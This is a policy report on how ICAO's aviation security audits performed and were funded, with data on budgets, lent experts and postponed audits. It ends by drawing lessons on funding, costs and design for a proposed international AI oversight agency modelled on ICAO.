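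Part of the increase in unresolved concerns may come from better detection. Since 2015 ICAO has scheduled audits by risk, so its auditors should spend more of their time in states with weak security. But the total also depends on how quickly states fix the problems, and from 2022 to 2024 ICAO confirmed ten new concerns while states resolved only four.

In the same three years, auditors raised 27 preliminary concerns about immediate risks, and states dealt with 17 of them in the few weeks before ICAO would have notified other members. This is the most direct evidence that audits change behaviour. However, ICAO says that states "mitigated" these concerns, which may mean they took temporary measures rather than lasting ones.

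### What outsiders have found

The most useful outside evidence comes from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which inspects about 300 foreign airports in roughly 100 countries that have direct flights to the United States, using a selection of ICAO's standards. *Aviation Security* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, analysed TSA's results from late 2005 to May 2011.

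Some airports met every standard that TSA checked, but TSA found serious failures at a number of others. Common problems included access control and the screening of passengers and baggage. ICAO's auditors had reported the same problems, and TSA's findings were independent evidence of them because TSA had its own inspectors and no stake in ICAO's programme. GAO left the numbers out of the public version of its report for security reasons.

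GAO's findings are less helpful on whether security was improving. As of 2011, TSA had not analysed its results for trends. GAO later found considerable differences between regions in 2012–2016, which TSA attributed partly to a lack of resources at airports. According to Defense Daily, a GAO official said that 70 per cent of TSA's 2016 data on the causes of deficiencies and the steps taken to correct them was blank. With these gaps, TSA could not easily explain why an airport had improved, even though it had its own inspectors and full access to their reports.

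TSA's inspections are another possible explanation for the progress that ICAO observed. From 2010 TSA aimed to visit high-risk airports every year and low-risk ones every three years, more often than ICAO did. US law also requires the government to act if it decides that a foreign airport's security is ineffective, and GAO reported in 2007 that the government had taken enforcement action when it thought this necessary. In 2008 the government issued a public notice that it could not determine whether Venezuela's airports were secure, because Venezuela had not let TSA inspect them since 2006.

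The United States also gave longer-term technical assistance to St Lucia, Liberia, Georgia, Haiti and Palau. According to Transportation Today's *GAO makes recommendations to improve foreign airport assessments, inspections despite recent improvements*, GAO's analysis supported TSA's view that training local staff could make airports less vulnerable over time. European governments had their own inspection system, and from 2008 the European Commission and TSA arranged joint visits.

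American and European pressure is unlikely to explain all of the early improvement, because it also applied to many of the 88 states that ICAO had not yet revisited. But it may have made ICAO's recommendations more effective, because a government expecting American inspectors the next year had another reason to fix the faults ICAO had listed. Comparing states with and without direct flights to the United States would help separate the two influences, but would require confidential results for each state.

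The UN Joint Inspection Unit's 2019 review, by Lozinskiy, examined ICAO's management and administration, not the effect of its audits. Scholarly attempts to measure the effect of the security audits seem to be rare, if there are any.

### ICAO's own case for its safety audits

In 2025 ICAO published an analysis of what its older programme of safety audits had achieved in 25 years. It projected how many fatal accidents there would have been after 1999 at the lowest ratio of fatal accidents to traffic recorded between 1975 and 1999. The actual number fell while traffic grew, so it dropped further below the projection over time.

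The projection uses the lowest earlier ratio, which makes it less alarmist than an average would have. But it also assumes that safety would have stopped improving in 1999 without new measures. Better aircraft, warning systems and pilot training would probably have reduced the accident rate anyway. ICAO credits several initiatives by states and the aviation industry, including the audits, and does not try to estimate the audits' share.

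The same report is less encouraging about how long improvements last. In the safety audits of 2022–2024, scores rose in 25 cases, by an average of 11.2 points, and fell in 17, by an average of 17.0, so total losses slightly exceeded total gains. If security oversight follows the same pattern, one good follow-up visit is weak evidence of a state's condition ten years later.

A similar analysis for security would be even weaker, because attacks are rarer than accidents and depend on the attackers' choices. A year without attacks may mean that security worked or that nobody tried. ICAO's Global Aviation Security Plan counted 69 acts of unlawful interference from 2011 to 2016, 21 of which killed a total of 884 people.

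### Paper compliance and secrecy

The journal editor Philip Baum attacked the whole approach when ICAO adopted that plan. In *Lead Editorial*, Baum (2017) called ICAO "toothless", though through no fault of its own, and asked why no airport was on an international blacklist when the European Union banned 178 airlines on safety grounds. He also complained that compliance with Annex 17 was only 71 per cent, which he took to mean that more than a quarter of the world's states fell short. The figure looks like an average score, which would not show how many states fell short, because every state could have met about 71 per cent of the standards.

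More seriously, Baum questioned the value of compliance. He cited reports that 70 to 80 per cent of covert tests were failing in the United States, a country with ample money for security. ICAO's auditors check whether a state has trained and certified its screeners and whether the screeners follow the procedures, but a state can do well on these checks while its screeners miss most hidden weapons.

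Member states raised a related concern at the 2016 Assembly, which asked ICAO to review its method so that audits would give reliable information about security measures "on the ground". A study group produced 26 recommendations. The 2019 Assembly endorsed them, and ICAO had finished carrying them out by the end of 2024. They gave the audits a more operational focus, and ICAO revised the compliance score to better reflect actual practice. These changes respond to the complaint about paperwork, but the score still does not measure how many weapons screeners find.

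ICAO keeps its security audit reports confidential to protect states and travellers, which makes all of this harder to check. Some of its safety audit reports are public. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) listed 14 states, including Canada, Ethiopia and Sudan, whose final safety reports were on a public website. Canada's security report became public only after a request under the country's access-to-information law and a complaint to the information commissioner, and extensive parts were removed.

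Governments can publicize their own results and have an obvious reason to choose the good ones. In *Uganda Aviation Scores Above Regional and Global Averages*, Tuhaise (2025) reported that Uganda had scored 81.6 per cent in its 2024 audit. After Thailand's audit in November 2025, The Nation wrote that ICAO's auditors had reported "significant improvements" at the closing session, but it gave no score. Taken together, such reports would make security look much better than ICAO's average does.

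ICAO has good reason to keep the details of a weak fence or a badly placed scanner secret, but less reason to withhold a state's overall score from the public, since an attacker could learn little about any particular airport from a single percentage. In a 2025 analysis, ICAO called the transparency of the safety audits "instrumental" in making aviation the safest mode of transport. Between 2014 and 2024, safety scores rose by an average of 7.7 per cent across the subjects audited, compared with about 4 per cent for security oversight between 2013 and 2024. The larger rise in safety scores is what one would expect if publicity helped, but the two programmes differ in too many other ways for it to prove that.

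## Renewed dependence on donors and lent staff since 2013

In a paper for the 2025 Assembly, ICAO wrote that its safety and security audit programmes had become "more dependent on extra-budgetary voluntary financial and in-kind contributions". In-kind contributions to the audits are mostly lent staff. ICAO gave no figures and did not separate the two programmes. The security audits have probably lost regular funding in real terms since 2010, and they have fewer experts on long loan than in 2013. They therefore seem to need more outside help but to be getting less.

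### What donors still paid for after 2011

ICAO kept asking for outside help with security. In May 2013, during the first budget period meant to cover the whole Plan of Action, it told the Assembly that it "must continue to rely" on voluntary contributions of money and staff (ICAO, 2013). Its priorities for this support were assistance to states, policy and guidance, and the introduction of continuous monitoring in the security audits. ICAO was looking for donors to support the new audit method less than three years after the Assembly had approved full integration.

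The voluntary security fund was much smaller by then. It started 2011 with $4.05 million (probably Canadian dollars), close to the sum of the surplus ICAO had expected and Canada's contribution. Over the next 27 months, Chile, Japan, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States added $2.73 million, or about $1.2 million a year, roughly a third of what states had given in 2006.

ICAO spent $2.86 million from the fund in those 27 months. Two-thirds went to assistance, and voluntary contributions helped ICAO raise the number of regional security officers from four to seven. ICAO reported no spending from the fund on the audits. It planned to spend another $6.3 million by the end of 2016, partly on posts outside the regular budget, but had only $4.3 million left. It needed $2.0 million in new contributions to cover the plan, so it was again relying on uncertain funding to employ staff.

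The audits' main outside support was lent staff. Eight experts were on long-term loan to ICAO's security programme in 2011–2013, and four of them, from Canada, France, Switzerland and the United States, worked in the audit section. ICAO also borrowed experts for shorter periods from 68 states and the European Union, including all the long-term lenders, though some of these experts may not have worked on audits. Full integration had not covered the salaries of lent staff.

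### Flat budgets and more work

For 2014–2016 ICAO adopted what it calls zero nominal growth, which kept states' average assessments at the 2013 level, according to its *2013 Financial Highlights*. It did the same in the next budget, using 2016 as the base (ICAO's *Financial Overview* describes the method). The total budget can still rise a little because the base is the last year of the previous budget and because ICAO has other income.

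The table shows the regular budget in millions of Canadian dollars. The figure for 2020–2022 is from the draft ICAO sent to the Assembly. The last two columns convert each budget to 2014–2016 prices, assuming annual inflation of 2 per cent (the Bank of Canada's target) or 3 per cent (the rate ICAO used to plan the 2026–2028 budget).

| Budget period | Regular budget | In 2014–2016 prices, 2% inflation | In 2014–2016 prices, 3% inflation |
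| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014–2016 | 286.5 | 286.5 | 286.5 |
| 2017–2019 | 302.1 | 284.7 | 276.5 |
| 2020–2022 | 322.7 | 286.5 | 270.3 |
| 2023–2025 | 357.6 | 299.2 | 274.1 |
| 2026–2028 | 376.6 | 296.9 | 264.1 |

Over the whole period, the budget grew by 4 per cent in real terms on the first assumption and shrank by 8 per cent on the second. General inflation is only a rough guide to ICAO's costs, because staff account for 83 per cent of the budget and ICAO follows a UN commission on their pay (ICAO, *Budget of the Organization 2026–2027–2028*, 2025). For the earlier years, a peer review for the United Nations Evaluation Group, a network of UN evaluation offices, similarly found that ICAO's money and staff had "almost remained the same" over ten years (UNEG, 2020).

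ICAO took on cybersecurity in 2015, a carbon offsetting scheme for airlines in 2016, coordination of the pandemic response in 2020 and rules for drones from 2021. A programme that stays in the regular budget can still lose funding, because every new task competes with it for roughly the same money.

Security's share of the budget is hard to follow because ICAO keeps changing the categories. In 2011–2013 security was a separate objective, with C$41.0 million, or 15 per cent of the total. From 2014 ICAO combined it with facilitation, which covers border formalities and travel documents. For 2026–2028 it combined security with safety under a goal that receives C$169.2 million, or 45 per cent, so these figures do not show whether security's own share has grown.

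The 2026–2028 budget gives the security audit programme C$9.2 million, or 2.4 per cent of the total. For 2008–2010, ICAO had planned to spend $7.8 million on its security audit section from regular and voluntary funds combined, or about C$9.0 million at the exchange rate it was using. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year between the two periods, matching that amount in 2026–2028 would take C$12.9 million. On these figures, the audits have lost more than a quarter of their funding in real terms.

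The actual loss could be smaller, because the two amounts may not cover the same costs. Two-thirds of ICAO's 2026–2028 budget is not assigned to a particular programme, and some of that money probably supports the audits.

Each audit also takes more work than it used to. Lengthening a visit from eight days to two weeks raises the total for a team of four from 32 to 56 auditor-days, and a government that lends an auditor does without its expert for almost twice as long.

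In *Aviation 2026–2028* (2025), a brochure for member states, ICAO blames its funding for the loss of several "critical capabilities", including expertise in accident investigation and aircraft noise, and the capacity to help states on the spot. The brochure was a request for more money, so ICAO had a reason to choose striking examples, but it did not name the security audits among them.

### From four lent experts to one

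In 2022–2024 only the United Kingdom lent an expert long-term to the security audits. The safety audits had long-term help from eight states (Canada, China, the Dominican Republic, France, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United States) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The safety programme also has two and a half times as much regular funding for 2026–2028, at C$22.9 million, though it covers many more subjects.

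ICAO's remark about growing dependence may therefore fit the safety audits better. For the security audits, ICAO could mean that it needs lent staff more than before, even though it has fewer on long loan. In the same paper, it asked states to nominate more experts for both long and short periods.

ICAO's roster of short-term auditors has held steady since 2015, but it cannot easily make up for the loss of three long-term experts in Montreal. An auditor on the roster may join a team for two weeks, while an expert who stays for years can lead teams, review corrective action plans and train others.

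ICAO could replace lent experts with permanent staff, but under a flat budget it would have to cut something else. Borrowing an expert from a government lets ICAO put off this choice for a few years. When the expert leaves, ICAO has no salary budgeted for a successor.

### Audits that states put off

ICAO reported 114 security audit "activities" in 2022–2024, but only 84 were audits. The rest were seven missions to check whether states had dealt with significant security concerns, one European inspection that ICAO observed, seven regional seminars, three training courses and 12 online sessions for auditors. Four of the online sessions had not taken place when ICAO compiled the figures.

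The number of audits rose from 16 in 2022, when aviation was still recovering from the pandemic, to 37 in 2023, then fell to 31 in 2024. Thirteen of these 84 audits relied on documents. ICAO averaged 28 audits a year, compared with the 40 a year it had planned for 2005–2007. At that rate, it would need almost seven years to audit all 193 members once.

States asked for postponements that affected 34 activities. ICAO also said that about 30 per cent of security audits were subject to such a request. The two figures are consistent if nearly all the postponed activities were audits, since 84 audits were carried out and 34 is 29 per cent of the combined total of 118.

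If all 118 had gone ahead, ICAO would have averaged 39 audits a year, almost exactly its old target. That is an upper limit, because some postponed audits may have taken place later in the same three years. Even so, the figure suggests that ICAO had the means to plan more audits than it carried out, and that in those years states' requests reduced the number of audits more than a shortage of money did.

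Lack of money and postponed audits are still linked. ICAO tells states each June which audits it plans for the following year, but many requests to postpone came very late. ICAO then had too little time to prepare an audit of another state and often had to cancel. According to ICAO, late changes also affected travel costs, auditors' workloads and on-the-job training. A government that has released an expert for two weeks may be less willing to do so again if the audit is cancelled.

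ICAO did not publish the reasons for the requests to postpone audits. A government may be short of staff or in the middle of an election or reorganization, or it may expect a bad result and want time to improve it. If states with weak security postpone more often, ICAO's average scores are too favourable, and the states that its risk-based schedule should prioritize are audited late. ICAO could test this by comparing the earlier scores of states that postponed with those of states that did not.

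Postponement is less common in the safety programme, where states put off ten activities and ICAO carried out 97. The comparison is rough because both totals include workshops and other work besides audits. One possible reason for the difference is that a twice-yearly ICAO bulletin lists the states that defer safety audits.

ICAO has begun to give states more notice of security audits. The Council also asked the 2025 Assembly to urge governments not to postpone or cancel audits without a compelling reason. More money would not solve the problem of postponed and cancelled audits, since ICAO needs the state's cooperation before its auditors can start work.

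### What the 2025 Assembly decided

The Assembly met in Montreal from 23 September to 3 October 2025. According to ICAO, the Assembly's Administrative Commission covered its whole agenda, including the budget, in one meeting and approved its report in a second. As in 2010, the Council had already made the important choices.

ICAO first estimated that its full business plan for 2026–2028 would cost C$703.5 million. After setting priorities, it still estimated that the regular budget would be C$89.6 million short if states' assessments did not rise. The Council proposed that states contribute an extra C$18.9 million for safety, security and other priorities, and the Assembly approved the resulting budget of C$376.6 million.

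ICAO said this budget absorbed a real-terms loss of C$22.2 million, partly offset by the extra assessments and other income. In its March brochure, ICAO estimated that it would need C$377.0 million for "zero real growth", calculated by adding 3 per cent a year to assessments at the 2025 level. The approved budget is only C$0.4 million below that, so ICAO can roughly maintain its 2025 level of activity if inflation stays at 3 per cent. Each additional tenth of a percentage point of inflation would cost it about C$1 million.

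The C$18.9 million is a one-time addition that ICAO will leave out of the baseline for 2029–2031. Unless the Assembly renews it, the next budget will start about 5 per cent lower. The regular budget also relies on C$26.7 million from ICAO's commercial activities. If they bring in less, ICAO will make up the difference first from its working capital and then from member states.

To help fill the remaining gap, the Council created a Strategic Fund with a target of C$10.5 million over three years. The Assembly endorsed the target and based each state's suggested contribution on the assessment scale. It also stated that the contributions were voluntary and not subject to the rules for states that fail to pay their dues. ICAO requested money for the security audits the same way in 2002, and states covered 77 per cent of those requests in 2002–2004, including earmarked money. At that rate, the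 fund would raise about C$8.1 million.

Unlike the old fund, the new one takes only unearmarked money, which donors cannot reserve for particular projects, and covers safety, security and other priorities, with no amount set aside for the security audits. The audits could receive some of this money, or some of the extra C$18.9 million, which ICAO had not yet allocated to particular programmes. Even if states fully funded it, the new fund and the extra assessments would together cover only a third of the C$89.6 million gap.

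ICAO held its first high-level pledging event on 24 September, during the Assembly. ICAO (2025) announced commitments from 13 countries, the European Union, Airbus and Boeing, but gave no amounts. It said the pledges would support regional capacity building, scholarships and a programme to attract young people to aviation, and did not mention audits. The United States, Japan and Germany, the three states with the largest suggested shares in the first security fund, were not among the 13 countries, though they may support ICAO in other ways.

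The Assembly's Executive Committee also sent the full Assembly a revised resolution on security policy, with two clauses about funding. According to ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 13* (2025), one directed the Secretary General to ensure the "long-term sustainability" of the security programme within the regular budget. The next urged states to contribute money and staff voluntarily, beyond that budget. The Secretary General can propose how to divide the money, but only the states can decide the total. Neither clause specifies which parts of the programme the regular budget must cover.

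ICAO's total revenue rose 6 per cent in 2025, to C$340.7 million, according to its accounts. The increase is a poor guide to audit funding, because total revenue includes much besides member states' assessed contributions. In 2017, for example, when the total was C$272.4 million, the UN's Joint Inspection Unit put the resources for technical cooperation projects at C$131.4 million. ICAO carries out these projects for governments and other donors, which pay for them separately.

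### Where voluntary support works and where it does not

Across all its work, ICAO received an average of about C$15 million a year in voluntary funding in 2022–2024, plus staff on loan worth about C$10 million a year. Together these equalled about a fifth of its regular budget. ICAO could hardly do without them, and they have clear advantages for some security work.

One advantage of voluntary contributions is that they can pay for urgent work between regular budgets. In October 2010, a few weeks after the Assembly had settled the budget for 2011–2013, explosives were found inside printer cartridges in air cargo. ICAO brought states together to strengthen its cargo rules, and the Council adopted new standards in November 2012. Voluntary contributions of about $290,000 helped pay for this and for other work on new threats, including ICAO's first global assessment of security risks. The next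 regular budget did not start until 2014.

Lent staff can also bring recent experience that ICAO would struggle to maintain among permanent employees. An inspector who worked at an airport last year knows the current equipment and common shortcuts. Lending staff may keep a government interested in the audits, since its experts return knowing more about what ICAO looks for.

These advantages are weaker reasons for funding the audits this way. ICAO knows years ahead that it will need to audit its members, so speed rarely matters. It can get recent experience from short-term auditors while paying its own staff to run the programme. A lent expert costs ICAO little, but a programme with only one such expert on long loan is exposed to a single government's staffing decisions.

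The influence of lent staff is harder to assess. Governments that can spare a specialist for several years tend to be rich or large, and their experts may bring their own country's ideas about good security to the job, but there is no public evidence that they have bent audit results. As a safeguard, when the Joint Inspection Unit reviewed ICAO in 2019, a committee of four Council representatives examined the secondments that states offered, and the Council's President made the final decision. The inspectors thought that this took up too much staff time and interfered with the Secretary General's job. The committee's members also represented governments, so the arrangement let states check one another but did not make ICAO independent of them.

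Regular funding for a larger audit programme would cost states little. Increasing the three-year budget of C$9.2 million for the security audits by half would cost about C$1.5 million a year and raise assessments by 1.4 per cent. A state assessed at 0.06 per cent would pay about C$920 more each year.

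## What the record implies for an AI agency modelled on ICAO

ICAO audits how governments supervise their airports and airlines, and other governments decide how to respond if one falls short. Several proposals for an international AI agency borrow this arrangement. Governments would supervise the AI companies on their territory, and the agency would check the governments. Curl (2024) complained in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* that proposals for such agencies often neglect funding. Two early proposals that draw on ICAO also neglect it.

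### Two proposals from 2023

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would work in three steps:

1. It would set minimum standards for national regulation. States might have to license advanced models, the companies that train them and large data centres.
2. It would examine each state's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certify the states that met the standards.
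3. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting AI chips to those states.

Trager and colleagues suggested that states should have to adopt the trade restrictions to be certified. Governments often hesitate to punish a state for breaking an agreement, because each would rather let another bear the cost. Under this rule the penalty would already be in national law, and governments would have to act together to avoid applying it.

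The design would probably appeal to states with leading AI companies, because only a state's own regulator would look inside its companies and international inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets or dangerous techniques. A state without a capable regulator could ask the agency to monitor companies on its behalf.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization, with ICAO as one of its precedents. The organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper treated ICAO's audits as more intrusive than self-reporting but less intrusive than inspecting data centres, which it compared to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

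Ho and colleagues also compared import restrictions on AI to bans on flights from places without "ICAO-certification". But ICAO reports what its auditors found rather than certifying states, and each government draws its own conclusions. An AI agency that issued certificates would have more direct power over trade than ICAO has, so its donors would have more reason to pressure it.

Neither proposal includes a budget for the new body. Trager and colleagues wrote that a group of aligned states "could invest" in creating it and that developing states could take part at low cost. Ho and colleagues thought financial support might persuade states to join, but did not say who would provide it.

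### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a US-led international forum that would set AI standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. He cited aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA as models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The article does not mention who would pay for the forum.

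The idea had been circulating for some weeks. In May, OpenAI backed a US-led body that would include China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In June, AI executives and G7 leaders discussed a forum, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments and civil society should have a role in setting the standards. Chesterman and Hall's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) instead argued for a global agency, on the grounds that AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. The same objection would apply to an agency funded by a few companies or powerful states.

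China has taken a different route. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) listed Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the founders but did not mention audits or funding. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog recommended ICAO to the new organization as an example of authority that comes from technical expertise. It also suggested starting with a broad treaty and adding obligations as states agree on them.

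ICAO is not the usual model for an AI agency that enforces standards. The literature review *International AI institutions* lists it under coordination of policy and regulation, while *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls the IAEA one of the most common examples for enforcing standards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a path to an IAEA-style agency. National AI safety institutes would first test models and share information. In the final phase, trial audits of data centres would check that nobody had tampered with monitoring features on the chips.

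### What ICAO's funding suggests

The 2023 proposals do not discuss how ICAO paid for its audits, so the lessons that follow are this report's inferences from ICAO's record.

A new agency could probably start quickly on voluntary money. ICAO carried out its first security audit 14 months after the September 2001 attacks, and donors gave nearly all the money it requested for the first year. Voluntary money is still a common way to start new work at ICAO. In a paper on the use of AI in aviation for its 2025 Assembly, ICAO (2025) listed voluntary contributions as possible support, along with a global seminar that the United Arab Emirates would host and pay for.

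An AI agency may find it easier to raise money than to spend it well. At the end of 2004 ICAO held almost as much unspent money for its security plan as it had spent in three years, partly because it was slow to fill posts. An AI agency would have to recruit specialists with well-paid alternatives, and few would accept a job that depended on next year's donations. Founders who want a fast start should therefore ask donors for multi-year commitments, at least for salaries.

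The founders should also decide when voluntary funding will end. ICAO took almost nine years to fund its security audits entirely from its regular budget. For an AI agency that began work in 2027, the same delay would last until 2036.

A new agency might make the change faster, since ICAO had to fit the audits into an existing budget that governments wanted to hold down. An AI agency's founders could write a scale of contributions into its first agreement, but they would have to negotiate it from nothing, whereas ICAO already had a scale that its members accepted.

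The agency's legal form affects how it can raise money. ICAO can claim assessed contributions because a treaty obliges its members to pay. Trager and colleagues left open whether their organization should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership, and noted that it would not need a treaty to give it specific powers. Without a treaty, however, it might not be able to require governments to fund it.

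An AI agency could instead make payment a condition of certification. That would be a much stronger sanction than ICAO's suspension of voting rights, but a lapsed certificate could then mean either weak oversight or an unpaid bill.

Curl argued that an AI agency should be able to carry out its core functions even if it lost all its voluntary contributions. He expected it to make decisions that upset the United States or China, and thought that neither should be able to disrupt its work by withdrawing money. ICAO's voluntary fund would not have met this standard, since the United States had provided a third of the money that states had paid in by September 2004. A US-led forum could easily depend even more on US money.

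Curl recommended limiting donors' influence through rules that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas had proposed. An agency could require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap any one donor's share and decide in advance which restrictions on money it would accept. If ICAO had capped each donor's share of its security fund at 25 per cent, it would have had to turn away about $1.25 million of the American money, or 11 per cent of the fund's contributions. It had enough left at the end of that year to afford this. Such a cap would be harder to keep in a fund with no surplus.

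Assistance needs a secure budget as much as auditing does. ICAO secured regular funding for its audits first and left donors to fund much of its assistance. The consequences could be worse in AI, because a poor state that failed its audit might lose access to markets and chips while it waited for a donor to help it improve.

Trager and colleagues included assistance in their design and cited ICAO's help to Kyrgyzstan as an example. After an audit there in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States worked with ICAO staff to train people in the country, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore hosted donated courses. The example shows that such help can work, but in this case it depended on other states' generosity.

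### How much an agency would cost

Curl compared the budgets of 20 international organizations and estimated that an AI agency that enforced standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year. ICAO's entire regular budget, about C$126 million a year, falls within that range. Its security audit programme has about C$3 million a year.

An agency that audited only states could cost much less than Curl's estimate. ICAO's voluntary fund paid roughly $70,000 per security audit in the programme's first cycle. If an audit of a state's AI oversight cost ten times as much and the agency audited 30 states every year, the audits would cost $21 million a year. Standard-setting and assistance would cost extra.

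Much of the saving would come from leaving the expensive work of testing models and investigating companies to national regulators. Rich states could afford this. Others might ask the agency to monitor companies for them, as Trager and colleagues suggested, and the agency would then need far more staff. Trager and colleagues argued that pooling this work would save states money, which is plausible, but the states most likely to use the service would also be among those least able to pay for it.

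Dividing the costs among members would also be difficult. Curl wanted contributions to reflect how much each member benefits, and cited the International Maritime Organization, which charges states according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets. Under a similar scale based on AI companies or computing power, the United States and China would probably pay the most. Many other states would see this as fair, but the agency would depend on the two governments it was most likely to offend, even if their payments were compulsory.

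### How well the analogy holds

When ICAO's Council decided in 2002 to audit security, ICAO already had 187 members, security standards dating from 1974, and three years' experience of compulsory safety audits. An AI agency would have to recruit members, set standards and gain experience of auditing while it tried to raise money, so its early years would probably be harder than ICAO's first years of security auditing.

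Trager and colleagues hoped for agreement on an AI organization's structure within six months of a summit, pointing out that governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month in 1944. But the convention did not include compulsory audits, which states accepted only in 1998.

They also cited a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers, as evidence that ICAO's system works. The fall supports international cooperation on aviation in general, but it is little evidence that audits work, because most of the period came before them and aircraft also became much safer.

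The great powers' interests are another difference. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that the permanent members of the UN Security Council largely agree on aviation but have somewhat divergent interests in AI. The United States has been the largest donor to the aviation security audits and has been willing to act against states with poor security, but it is also home to several of the AI companies that most need oversight. A small country could hardly punish weak American regulation by refusing American AI, and it might harm itself by trying.

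Curl doubted that governments would join an enforcement agency, whatever its budget. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply chain for AI hardware, and he asked why they would defer to an international body when they and a few allies could set standards and control exports themselves. One answer is that in aviation, the United States inspects foreign airports itself and has still paid for ICAO's audits.

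Expertise is a harder problem. ICAO borrows its inspectors from governments, but according to Trager and colleagues, a small number of private organizations hold most of the knowledge needed to write AI standards. An employee on loan from one of these organizations could learn a competitor's secrets or help write lenient rules for the employer they expected to return to.

Company staff can still be useful in setting standards, as industry experts are at ICAO. The agency could also borrow auditors from governments' AI institutes, which would be closer to ICAO's practice. But perhaps few governments have enough specialists to lend, and ICAO's own security audits have lost most of their long-term lenders.

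The standards would also need to change faster. ICAO's urgent security amendment of December 2001 did not apply until almost seven months later. Ho and colleagues warned that international standard-setting is usually slow, and suggested working with faster expert bodies. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that experts disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. Even so, it treats aviation's mandatory reporting and sharing of incidents as a useful example for AI.

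An eight-day visit, typical of ICAO's early security audits, also seems unlikely to be enough. In that time, auditors could probably establish whether an AI regulator had legal powers, a record of using them and qualified staff, since these change slowly. But they could not learn much about a model that a company released a month later. SiliconANGLE noted that inspectors can examine an aircraft physically, whereas companies train models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

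*Beyond Training* (2026) finds a closer parallel in aviation's checks on individual flights, which could inspire checks on each deployment of a model, or even each use. These checks could complement audits of states but would require much more technical work. Both *Beyond Training* and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) conclude that AI governance cannot simply copy an existing institution.

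The strongest case for the ICAO model is political, because governments that would never let foreign inspectors into their leading AI companies might accept an audit of their regulator. Supporters of an IAEA-style agency could reply that such an audit would miss a company that deceived its regulator, or a regulator that ignored violations. ICAO's auditors address this problem in aviation by visiting at least one airport as well as the national authority. An AI agency could similarly observe a few of the regulator's own inspections, if governments allowed it.

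### Who checks AI companies in late 2026

An agency of this kind would need national overseers to audit. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI said in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its testing partnerships with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had led to concrete improvements in its systems.

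OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for making CAISI the main federal institution for the safety of advanced AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's release. Anthropic proposed a system closer to that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests.

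ICAO expects a national authority to be able to enforce corrections. An auditor using ICAO's criteria would therefore find a serious weakness in a regulator that could test models but not stop their release.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, but at very different levels. In 2024 Curl put the British institute's budget at £100 million, or about $132 million, and the budget of CAISI's predecessor at $10 million. The British institute did more, including awarding research grants.

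There are also private checks. Anthropic and OpenAI have embedded outside assessors, and an accord between the White House and leading AI companies provides for outside auditors. An ICAO-style agency would not replace these assessors and auditors, because they examine companies directly, but it could check whether governments ensure that they are competent and independent.

Auditors' independence depends partly on who pays them and who can dismiss them. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for another if it dislikes the findings, much as a donor to ICAO's voluntary fund could stop contributing. Publishing the findings and fixing the auditor's term in advance would reduce this risk.

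Compulsory fees would reduce it further. Curl calculated that an international agency could raise about $10 million a year by charging some 45 leading AI companies roughly $200,000 each for legally required audits. That is more than three times the annual budget of ICAO's security audits. An agency that audited only states could not charge companies for audits, but national regulators could, and governments could use part of the fees to pay their contributions to the agency.
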